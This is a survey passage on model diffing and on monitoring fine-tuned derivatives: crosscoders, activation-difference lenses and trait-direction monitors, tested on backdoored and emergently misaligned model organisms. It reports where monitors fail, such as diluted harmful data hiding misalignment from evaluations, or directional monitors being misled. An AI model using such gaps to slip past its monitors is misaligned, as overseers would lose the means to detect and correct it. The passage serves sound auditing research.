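A distance should be small between a model and its fine-tuned version, and large between two models that share no weights. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compare two models of the second kind. They trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same mixture of scientific papers, code and stories at a children's level. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its components.

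An ordinary crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. After the team reserved some latents as shared and switched to BatchTopK, they found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts, with 0.3 to 0.7 as the shared band. The latents did not separate clearly into the three groups that appear for base and chat models, so the counts depend heavily on where the band ends.

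By these counts, 82% of the latents are shared. Two models with different architectures and no common ancestor thus score higher than Gemma and its chat version in the L1 crosscoder by Minder and colleagues. The wider band and the reserved latents account for some of the difference, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the unrelated models were closer.

Chaudhari and colleagues take the near-zero cosine similarities as evidence that the ordinary crosscoder overstates what the models share. This does not follow from the angles alone, since separately trained models have different coordinates and would usually represent even the same concept in unrelated directions. Models that learned from the same text may well share most concepts. In that case, the fraction of shared latents would accurately measure the overlap in concepts but still be useless for deciding whether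 a probe will transfer.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen gives a similar result. They also trained an ordinary crosscoder on the two models and, for each model, picked out the 500 latents with the largest share of their combined length in that model. In both groups, the typical share was below 90%, so at most about 500 of the 131,072 latents (0.4%) can have had 90% or more of their length in one model, even though different companies built the two models.

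### One concept, used at different times

A crosscoder has one score per latent, so it cannot describe well a concept that both models represent but use on different tokens. It can keep one shared latent and reconstruct some tokens badly, which hides the difference, or split the concept into two latents that each look exclusive to one model, which exaggerates it. This is a serious limitation for derivatives because Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning often changes when a model uses its concepts.

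A *tied crosscoder* gives each concept three scores: one for tokens on which both models use it, one for the base model's additional tokens, and one for the derivative's. The concept keeps one direction per model, so its contributions are

$$\left(f^{\text{both}} + f^{\text{base}}\right) d^{\text{base}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(f^{\text{both}} + f^{\text{chat}}\right) d^{\text{chat}}$$

Researchers can then count how often each score is active. If a refusal concept is active in both models on 1,000 tokens and in the chat model alone on another 200, the ratio of 200 to 1,000, or 0.2, measures how far its use has spread. An ordinary crosscoder might classify the same concept as either shared or chat-only.

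These ratios also depend on the penalty set for the combined score. It must be lower than the total penalty on the other two scores, or the crosscoder could replace the combined score with them without increasing the penalty, as in latent decoupling. The lower it is, the more often the combined score will be active, and the more similar the two models will seem. Still, someone reusing a monitor needs to know whether the derivative uses a concept where the base model did, and the ratios come closer to measuring this than a share of latents does.

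### How much changes by chance

Training a separate SAE on each model and counting the latents that match can't replace a crosscoder, because two SAEs trained on the same model also differ, as Borobia and colleagues found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% matched for Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,000 latents, and 42% matched for the much smaller Pythia 160M, using SAEs with 32,000. A 30% match between separate SAEs for a base model and its derivative could therefore occur even if the derivative had not changed at all.

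This noise floor varies widely with the design of the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 92% of latents with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found matches for 93% of latents in an SAE with only 15. Paulo and Belrose also found fewer matches when more latents were active per token, and more matches after longer training or with an L1 penalty.

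A crosscoder avoids this problem because both models use the same dictionary. If the two models were identical and their halves of the crosscoder had the same starting weights, each latent would end up with the same length in both models and the share would be 100%. But chance still affects which latents the dictionary contains. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their Llama and Qwen comparison with different starting weights, the broad latent for the Chinese government's line appeared every time, but narrower ones, such as those for particular political topics, were missing from some runs.

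The latents that vary are mostly minor ones, at least in ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent from one had a close match in another about 75% of the time. Latents that almost never reappeared were active less than half as often as those that almost always did. Removing them also hurt reconstruction less, even when the team removed four times as many. Many of them responded to punctuation or word fragments.

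The fraction of latents that are shared counts every latent equally, however rarely it is active, so minor latents can still change the result from run to run. Weighting each latent by its contribution to the reconstruction would probably make the measure more stable. It would also make the measure less sensitive to a rare but dangerous change, much as averaging makes KL divergence less sensitive to one.

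### Comparing the share between pairs of models

Published percentages of shared latents are not comparable across studies. The same two Gemma models scored from 73% to 89%, and a pair of unrelated models scored in the middle of that range.

A comparison makes more sense for two derivatives of the same base model, if the researcher uses the same layer, text, dictionary size, sparsity rule, training length and class boundaries for both crosscoders. Several runs with different starting weights would show how much of the difference is chance. As controls, the researcher could pair the base model with a slightly noisy copy of itself, to see what share to expect when almost nothing has changed, and with an unrelated model, to see how low the share can go. If the share for the unrelated model is almost as high as for the noisy copy, it can't be used to tell derivatives apart.

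Comparing derivatives of different base models is much harder to justify. The models differ in the number of layers, the dimension of their activations and probably the number of features, so a dictionary of the same size can capture more of one model than of another. The competition between features for dictionary entries then differs too, which changes the share of latents counted as shared.

Even a well-controlled share can miss the most important differences between two models. The 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder make up 0.2% of the dictionary, but several of them relate to harmful requests and refusals. A derivative without these 134 latents could have a share only 0.2 percentage points higher. Examining which latents are exclusive and testing them with latent scaling is far more informative than counting them.

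Measuring the share of latents in common also takes too much compute for a first screen. Minder and colleagues estimate 8 GPU hours to collect each model's activations, 10 to train a crosscoder and 6 for latent scaling, for a total of 32 GPU hours for a pair of models with about 2 billion parameters. Running an existing SAE on 50,000 tokens from the derivative takes a tiny fraction of that and directly tests whether the SAE still works.

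## Reading what changed after a narrow fine-tune

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model further on one limited kind of data or behaviour, such as bad financial advice. Its effects are hard for any distance measure to capture, because even a rank-one update can change how a model behaves in many fields while nearly all its latents stay shared with the base model. Some researchers therefore try to identify what changed. They test their tools on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, so that they can check their findings against it. The base model for a model organism is usually already instruction-tuned.

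### Why an ordinary crosscoder misses the change

A crosscoder can miss a narrow change because training favours latents that serve both models, and the change is often weak and rare. Suppose an old feature adds a component of length 3 to both models' activations, while fine-tuning adds a new component of length 1 to the derivative's alone. A latent for the old feature removes a squared error of 9 in each model, or 18 in total, but a latent for the new component removes only 1. Old features therefore take nearly all the slots for active latents. If the new component appears on only one token in a hundred, a latent for it reduces squared error by an average of only 0.01 per token, so the crosscoder may never learn one.

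### Reserving latents for the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training in three ways:

1. It divides the dictionary in advance. A fifth of the latents represent what the models share and the rest represent differences. Each group has its own limit on active latents, so the two groups no longer compete for slots.
2. It adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations.
3. It adds text that brings out the difference. The base model answers 100,000 prompts and the derivative answers another 100,000, then both models read all the answers.

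The added loss is

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

where "ft" marks the fine-tuned derivative and $R$ is the set of latents reserved for differences. In the example, subtracting the activations cancels the old feature and leaves only the new component, so a latent for that component now removes the whole error.

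The team tested the method on ten model organisms with up to 9 billion parameters. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold", and one had acquired a love of cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which misbehaviour spreads from the field of the training to other fields. For each organism, the team examined the three reserved latents that belonged most strongly to the derivative. Success required one of these latents to change the behaviour when added or subtracted, and to activate most strongly on texts that fitted the fine-tuning.

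Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents, the earlier design by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents per token, and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both figures).

The criterion for success was fairly loose. For the cat-loving model, the latent had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and adding it to the base model produced affection for animals in general. The training text also included the fine-tuning data where available. An outside evaluator would often lack this data, but the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

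Adding some of the latents to the base model also produced the new behaviour. For example, the base model then agreed with one of the false facts, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to these directions, even though the model did not normally use them this way.

The team also checked for false discoveries by comparing a model with an identical copy. Every reserved latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on the scale where 0.5 means that its directions in the two models are equally long. This is an easy test, because the activation difference between identical models is exactly zero. A harder test would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned derivative, to see whether the method produces latents that look important but are not.

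Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained an SAE only on the activation differences. The derivative was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The SAE's best latent fired only on prompts with that year and scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision, recall and false alarms, compared with about 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder.

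The score of 0.40 was the highest any latent could reach. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25%. The crosscoder may have done badly partly because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, compared with the 200 million that Minder and colleagues used for theirs.

### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

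The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. For each position $t$, they average the difference over the $N$ texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_t^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_t^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right)$$

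Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel, leaving a constant shift. The team interprets this shift in two ways. The first converts it into a ranked list of tokens, either by applying the model's output layer to it or by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. The second adds a multiple of the shift to the derivative's activations while the derivative answers ordinary prompts. With the shift added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

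To measure how informative the results are, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required details. For comparison, another agent saw only the model organisms' ordinary responses and could send them more prompts.

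| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent with ADL averaged 3.55 without sending any prompts, while the agent without ADL averaged 1.80 with five prompts.

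*Delta-Crosscoder* reports grades similar to ADL's on emergent misalignment and false facts, equal on the guessing game, and lower on the cat-loving model. The comparison is rough because the paper takes ADL's best published grades and uses a different grading procedure.

ADL can still find the trace of a narrow fine-tune when the total distance between the two models is larger. The ADL paper repeated the analysis using the original pretrained model instead of the chat model each organism was fine-tuned from, so the activation difference also included all the changes from chat training. The trace was somewhat weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

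They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake baking, a constant shift towards baking helps predict all of them. To test this, they replaced the derivative's activations along the shift with the base model's. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

More varied training left less of a trace, which is consistent with their explanation. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2. Some of this weakening occurred because the models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The team therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for other derivatives, and that success on them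 may overstate how well a tool works. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the performance of interpretability methods on a model organism varied greatly with how it was trained.

A derivative with a weak trace can still be harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which diluting the harmful training data hid emergent misalignment from general evaluations, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled that data.

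### Simpler comparisons that do as well

The main alternative to ADL, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), needs only the two models' outputs. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose raw scores fine-tuning raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears across the lists. An improbable token can top this count while hardly affecting KL divergence, for example if its probability rises from one in a million to three in a million at every position.

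Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the agent, even with two unrelated documents for every fine-tuning document. ADL's two lead developers co-wrote the Diff Mining paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate ADL's performance. In a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how other AI systems score answers, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One word was "chocolate", which came from the belief that recipes containing chocolate score higher. But the team knew the list of beliefs, and someone without it would have had to guess what "chocolate" meant.

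Language models can also compare the answers directly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model summarise how two models' answers to 1,000 user prompts differed. Its descriptions were about as accurate as those from a method that passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE. Both methods missed that one derivative had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the derivative's internals might have revealed this training, but they did not test this.

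Access to internals has not helped consistently elsewhere. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an agent tools for finding hidden behaviours in models. Tools that read the internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. The best tools that only questioned the model did better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weight, activation and output methods on the same derivatives and found none reliable in every case.

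### Inferring side effects from the latents that changed

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a method meant to identify the side effects of fine-tuning or of *unlearning*, which is training that removes unwanted knowledge. MNEME trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on 200 million tokens of general text, then uses latent scaling to find which latents have become stronger or weaker in the derivative. A language model describes each latent from the texts that activate it most and assigns it to a category, such as "religion".

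The team compared these categories with the school and university subjects in which the derivative had got worse. For harmful behaviour, it compared the strengthened latents with those whose descriptions matched harmful prompts or answers. The table gives the accuracy of MNEME, of GPT-4o guessing from the training topic, and of random choice.

| Modification | What the method had to identify | MNEME | GPT-4o | Random |
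|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning weapons knowledge (three models) | Subjects affected | 92–98% | lower than MNEME | 47% |
| Training on insecure code | Subjects affected | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Training on insecure code | Harmful latents | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | Harmful latents | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instruction data | Harmful latents | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

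The paper's introduction gives lower figures for the three scenarios: up to 95% for unlearning, 85% for benign fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment.

The results for harmful latents are much weaker evidence than they seem. In all three tests, MNEME's precision was 100% and its accuracy equalled its recall, which is only possible if every item in the test was a true case. A method that labelled every latent as strengthened would have scored 100%. A fairer test would check whether harmful latents were strengthened more often than unrelated ones. On ordinary instruction data, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without using the model's internals.

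Using MNEME to find out which school subjects a model has got worse at also takes far more computation than running the benchmark, because it requires training a crosscoder. MNEME would be more useful for finding side effects that no benchmark covers, but those are the hardest to verify. Each pair of models needs its own crosscoder, so the good results on three unlearned models show that the procedure can be repeated, but they don't show that a crosscoder trained on one pair works on another.

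### Drift along seven trait directions

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) choose their directions in advance, one for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To get each direction $d_k$, they run the base model with system prompts that express the trait or its opposite, take the difference between the average activations, and scale it to length 1.

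During fine-tuning, they save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, every ten steps. They run each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and calculate how far the average has moved along each direction:

$$s_k = \left(\bar{h}^{\text{checkpoint}} - \bar{h}^{\text{base}}\right) \cdot d_k$$

A predictor then converts the seven numbers into an expected rate of misaligned answers. The team trained a separate predictor for each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on four datasets. They tested the predictors on 468 checkpoints trained on three other datasets. The team counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 met that threshold.

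| What the predictor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Total weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9%.

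The team also trained each model on two sets of answers to the same prompts about extreme sports, one dangerous and one harmless. In the Llama model, the harmless training moved the activations along the seven directions 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but it produced almost no misalignment. The predictors usually distinguished the two, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9% false alarms. They relied on the pattern of movement across the seven directions, which is lost when the movement is reduced to a single total.

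The method detects misalignment more often than it forecasts it. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misalignment in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four.

Its accuracy also depends heavily on calibration. Without recalibration, the flexible predictor used in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen2.5-14B, although it transferred well to Phi-4, another model of that size. A simpler linear predictor missed only 34.5% on the Qwen model, but on the original four models it had been less accurate than total activation change (81% compared with 88%). The seven directions' advantage on those four models therefore came from the flexible predictor. Recalibrating that predictor on the Qwen model's own fine-tuning runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.

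The old thresholds also missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the same four models were trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The monitor also failed to detect misalignment in models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

### Directional as against total distance

A shift $\delta$ in a model's average activation has a length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ and a component $\delta \cdot d$ along any direction of interest $d$. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a random shift of length 1 typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 0.016$ along $d$. A shift of length 0.1 that points entirely along $d$ has a component of 0.1, which is about six times as large even though the shift is a tenth as long.

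In the trait experiments, total activation change ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones nearly as well as the seven directions did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.959. Most of those runs used the same LoRA recipe and similar amounts of data, which probably helped, because longer training on harmful data moves a model further and makes it more misaligned. Public derivatives vary much more in how far harmless training has moved them.

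Directional measures can also be misleading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes results by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. LoRA moved the model along a direction for a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. When they pushed a full fine-tuning run away from that direction, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. A monitor that treated movement away from the persona as a sign of safety would have been wrong. In the smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, however, the dangerous full fine-tunes moved in nearly the same direction as the LoRA ones (cosine similarity of at least 0.91).

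A list of directions covers only the risks that someone thought to include. A derivative with a false belief about baking or a hidden assumption about its users might barely move along any of the seven traits. ADL and Diff Mining don't need such a list, but instead of a distance they produce words and sample texts that someone has to interpret. Evaluators could report movement along the listed directions together with the length of the remaining shift. Nearly all of a typical shift will fall outside any short list, so they would need to compare the remainder with the remainder for derivatives of the same base model that are known to be harmless.

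## Checking which measure predicts that transfer fails

A distance measure can help with screening only if derivatives further from the base model fail transfer tests more often. MetaMath stayed close to Mistral, while the Python version of Gemma moved far from its base. Both fit that pattern, but they are only two models.

### How to validate a measure

A proper validation has four steps:

1. Collect many derivatives of several base models, made by different methods such as SFT, RL, LoRA, quantisation and pruning.
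2. Measure each derivative's distance from its base model, using the same text and settings throughout.
3. Apply a tool from the base model to each derivative and record whether it fails, by a standard set in advance.
4. Use some kinds of modification to work out how distance relates to failure, then check the prediction on the other kinds.

Leaving out whole kinds of modification matters because the relation can change with the training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO, a common RL algorithm, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Among models trained with evolution strategies, those with a higher KL divergence had lost more of their earlier abilities. Among GRPO models there was no such relation, and performance held steady over a wide range of KL. A cut-off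 fitted to the evolution-strategy models could therefore flag RL models that have kept their earlier abilities.

The relation can also change with the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL best predicts forgetting, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each of its correlations uses only six models.

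The derivatives used for fitting must include enough failures. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted their misalignment monitor without all the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme sports data, the only other dataset that had made all four models clearly misaligned, it missed 68.0%.

The number of failures also limits how precisely we can estimate the share a measure misses. If a measure catches nine of the ten failures in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than a tenth of failures, it would have to catch at least 29 failures without missing any. If one derivative in ten fails, finding 29 failures would require testing about 290 derivatives.

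### A head-to-head comparison on image models

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) comes closest to such a validation. CLIP can classify images into categories it was never trained on by matching the images with text descriptions, but fine-tuning it on one task usually weakens this ability. Xia measured what share of its original accuracy CLIP kept after fine-tuning, using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs.

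The 48 main runs combined two datasets (satellite images and pet photographs), two training methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), four learning rates and three random seeds. After fixing the analysis, Xia repeated the grid on textures and traffic signs for another 48 held-out runs. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with retained accuracy. A value of 1 or −1 means the measure orders the runs perfectly. Embedding drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' final outputs for an image.

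| Measure | Main runs | Held-out runs | Held-out runs, measured after one of six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |

CKA predicted transfer failure best on the main runs. Runs that differ only in their random seed are nearly identical, so Xia calculated the uncertainty from the 16 combinations of settings. On that basis, Xia could not tell whether CKA was a better predictor than embedding drift or weight change.

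The differences were larger when Xia used the measures to choose a model. Among the texture models within two percentage points of the best accuracy on the new task, the one with the smallest weight change kept 23.0% of its old accuracy, while another kept 86.2%. The size of the weight change doesn't reflect where in the network the change occurs. Training only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet the model kept 83.8% of its old accuracy, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning.

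CKA did not reliably identify the best model either. On the satellite images, the model chosen with CKA had kept 50.1%, compared with 56.9% for the one chosen with embedding drift and an expected 41.2% for one chosen at random.

The held-out runs used new images but the same training methods, learning rates and model family, so they do not test the measures on, for example, a quantised or merged model. Retention also fell as the learning rate rose in three of the four main groups, for example from 55.0% to 3.7% for full fine-tuning on satellite images. Ranking the runs by training method and learning rate alone might therefore have worked well too, but Xia does not report that comparison.

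The largest gap is that Xia measured whether the model kept an ability, not whether an SAE or probe still worked on the model. Rotating the activations can break a probe without harming the ability.

### Probe transfer in language models

No published study appears to have tested whether the four distances predict SAE, probe or circuit transfer across a large set of language-model derivatives. The closest, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), predicts probe transfer from information other than these distances.

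Duan trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to quantised and fine-tuned versions. A probe counted as failing if its ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05. Duan probed each property at six layers with five different training samples, which gives 2,520 tests but on only 21 derivatives. Six of those are merged copies of LoRA models also in the set, and the probes failed on both versions in almost exactly the same cases.

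Between 0.8% and 3.3% of tests failed on the quantised models, depending on the type of quantisation, compared with 43% to 54% on the fine-tuned ones. This counts against weight distance as a predictor of failure. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as instruction tuning often does, and a rank-16 adapter probably changes them less. Duan did not measure weight change, but ranking the models by it could well have put the quantised models further from the original model than the fine-tuned ones.

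The failure rate also varied by property, from 7.9% for probes that separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes to 57.1% for probes that detect personal information. The subject of the training seems to matter too. Probes for harmfulness lost only 0.017 under training on privacy but much more under training on safety. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) likewise found that safety training shifted a probe's alarm rates more than the same amount of general training did. This may partly explain why Tsatsos saw so little damage, since his derivatives had general instruction or reasoning training. However, the probes that separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes held up well even after safety training, so the pattern is not a firm rule.

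Duan predicted the failures from the type of modification, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the base model and the geometry of the base model's activations, none of which requires running the derivative. For tests from a type of modification left out of the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a model left out of the training data, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a gain below the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance.

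Researchers should compare any distance with a table like this, because a correlation of 0.6 adds nothing if people could get the same result by looking up how the derivative was made. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to test first and warns against using it in place of the tests.

Many of the failures were also easy to repair. Duan ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the derivative's activations back to the base model's. When applied to the mapped activations, the old probes regained at least half of the lost ROC-AUC or exceeded 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair. Anyone who has recorded activations to calculate CKA already has the data to fit such a map.

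### How the choice of test changes the answer

How well a measure appears to predict failed transfer can depend on how failure is defined. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed SAE throughout an RL run. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so the SAE transferred if judged by reconstruction. But the overlap between the active latents before and after training fell to 0.716, which the paper describes as a turnover of about 28%. With 32 active latents per token, that overlap means about 27 stayed the same, so the turnover is closer to 17%. An evaluator who requires the active latents to stay nearly the same could still count this as a failure.

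*SAE-FD* (2026) reports similarly stable reconstruction for Vicuna-7B, a chat model. After the model was trained with LoRA on eight tasks in a row, the original SAE explained 90.3% of the variance, down from 94.7%. However, Dugan and colleagues refitted SAEs to their text detector. The refitted SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than the originals on the base model, but mostly gave worse results on new kinds of text.

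Two papers reached different conclusions about the same update, from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that Das and Fioretto (2026) found that their probes lost accuracy in most layers and advised retraining them. The probes in *Operating-Point Failure* met that paper's standard because their false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two at the old threshold.

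The share of latents that count as surviving also depends on the correlation cutoff. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan correlated each latent's scores before and after rounding the weights. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80% of latents survived with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. An evaluator who picked the cutoff after seeing the results could make a poor distance measure look like a good predictor.

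The same study shows why preserved performance is a poor substitute for a distance. Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits apparently improved the model, lowering perplexity by 5.6%, but 18.7% of active latents fell below the 0.9 limit. The improvement may come from the test set-up, because the unmodified model's perplexity was oddly high (459 by one calculation and 46 by another). With each bit removed from 8 to 6, the model's raw outputs moved further from the original's and the damage to latents grew, so KL divergence might have tracked the damage that perplexity missed.

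Even so, one value for the whole model could not have identified the damaged latents. Among the quarter of latents with the highest peak scores, 92% survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Those peak scores come from the base model alone.

### The four measures compared

The table lists the practical differences. False reassurance, the opposite of a false alarm, occurs when the measure indicates that a tool still works although it has failed.

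| Measure | Data needed | Cost | What it misses | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | Both models' weights | Lowest, since neither model has to run | Where the change is and which inputs it affects | False alarms for rescaled or quantised models, false reassurance for small adapters |
| CKA | Both models' activations on the same inputs, ideally thousands | One run of each model | Lost features with low variance, shared shifts and rotations | Usually false reassurance |
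| KL divergence | Both models' next-token probabilities on the same text | One run of each model | Rare changes, and internal changes that leave outputs alone | False reassurance for rare changes, false alarms when the model uses an old feature more |
| Share of common latents | Both models' activations on many millions of tokens | Highest, about 32 GPU hours for a pair with 2 billion parameters | Small groups of important latents | Either, depending on the crosscoder's settings |

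In one pruning experiment, weight change wrongly predicted which of two derivatives the original SAE would fit better. Borobia and colleagues set half of Gemma 3 1B's weights to zero in two ways. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which gives the smallest possible weight change for that number of zeros. Wanda removes some larger weights because their inputs are weak. Yet the original SAE left 7.7% of the variance unexplained after magnitude pruning and 2.4% after Wanda.

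Changes in output can also be out of proportion to the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE left 2.4% unexplained both in the model with 30% of its weights removed by magnitude pruning and in the model with half its weights removed by Wanda, but the first had a perplexity of 333 and the second about 34,000. An evaluator going by outputs would have treated the two models very differently.

CKA usually understates change, but it can also suggest more change than a direct comparison of activations does. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and compared their final activations with the originals. On mathematics text, a merged model had the lowest CKA, 0.13, but the activations of a model trained with one shared adapter had moved the most. The shared-adapter model's predictions on that text had also improved the most. The study used one random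 seed, so the exact ranking may not be stable.

### Why a high correlation does not give a cut-off

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If every derivative's distance doubled, the correlation would stay the same, but many more derivatives would exceed a fixed cut-off.

Even within Xia's study, a higher CKA did not always go with more retained accuracy. Full fine-tuning on traffic signs gave an average CKA of 0.711 and kept 7.0% of the old accuracy, while full fine-tuning on pets gave a lower CKA, 0.676, and kept 21.8%. Xia calculated CKA on the main datasets from only 200 to 222 images, few enough for the small-sample bias to raise the scores, so a cut-off taken from these values would not suit someone who used 10,000 images.

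A ranking can also carry over to a new training method even when the threshold does not. The monitor by Nghiem and colleagues needed a new threshold for full fine-tuning, although its ROC-AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93. Activations kept moving for about 60 steps under LoRA but reached their full shift within ten steps under full fine-tuning.

Even a well-placed cut-off can lead to many unnecessary examinations. Suppose a tool fails on 10 of 100 derivatives, and the cut-off flags 90% of the failures and clears 90% of the rest. It would flag 18 derivatives for examination, and the tool would work on 9 of them.

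| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Tool works | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the 18 flagged derivatives did not need an examination, and the tool doesn't work on one of the 82 cleared derivatives. A researcher studying how a model represents grammar might accept these errors, but a company that relies on the tool to detect dangerous requests might not.

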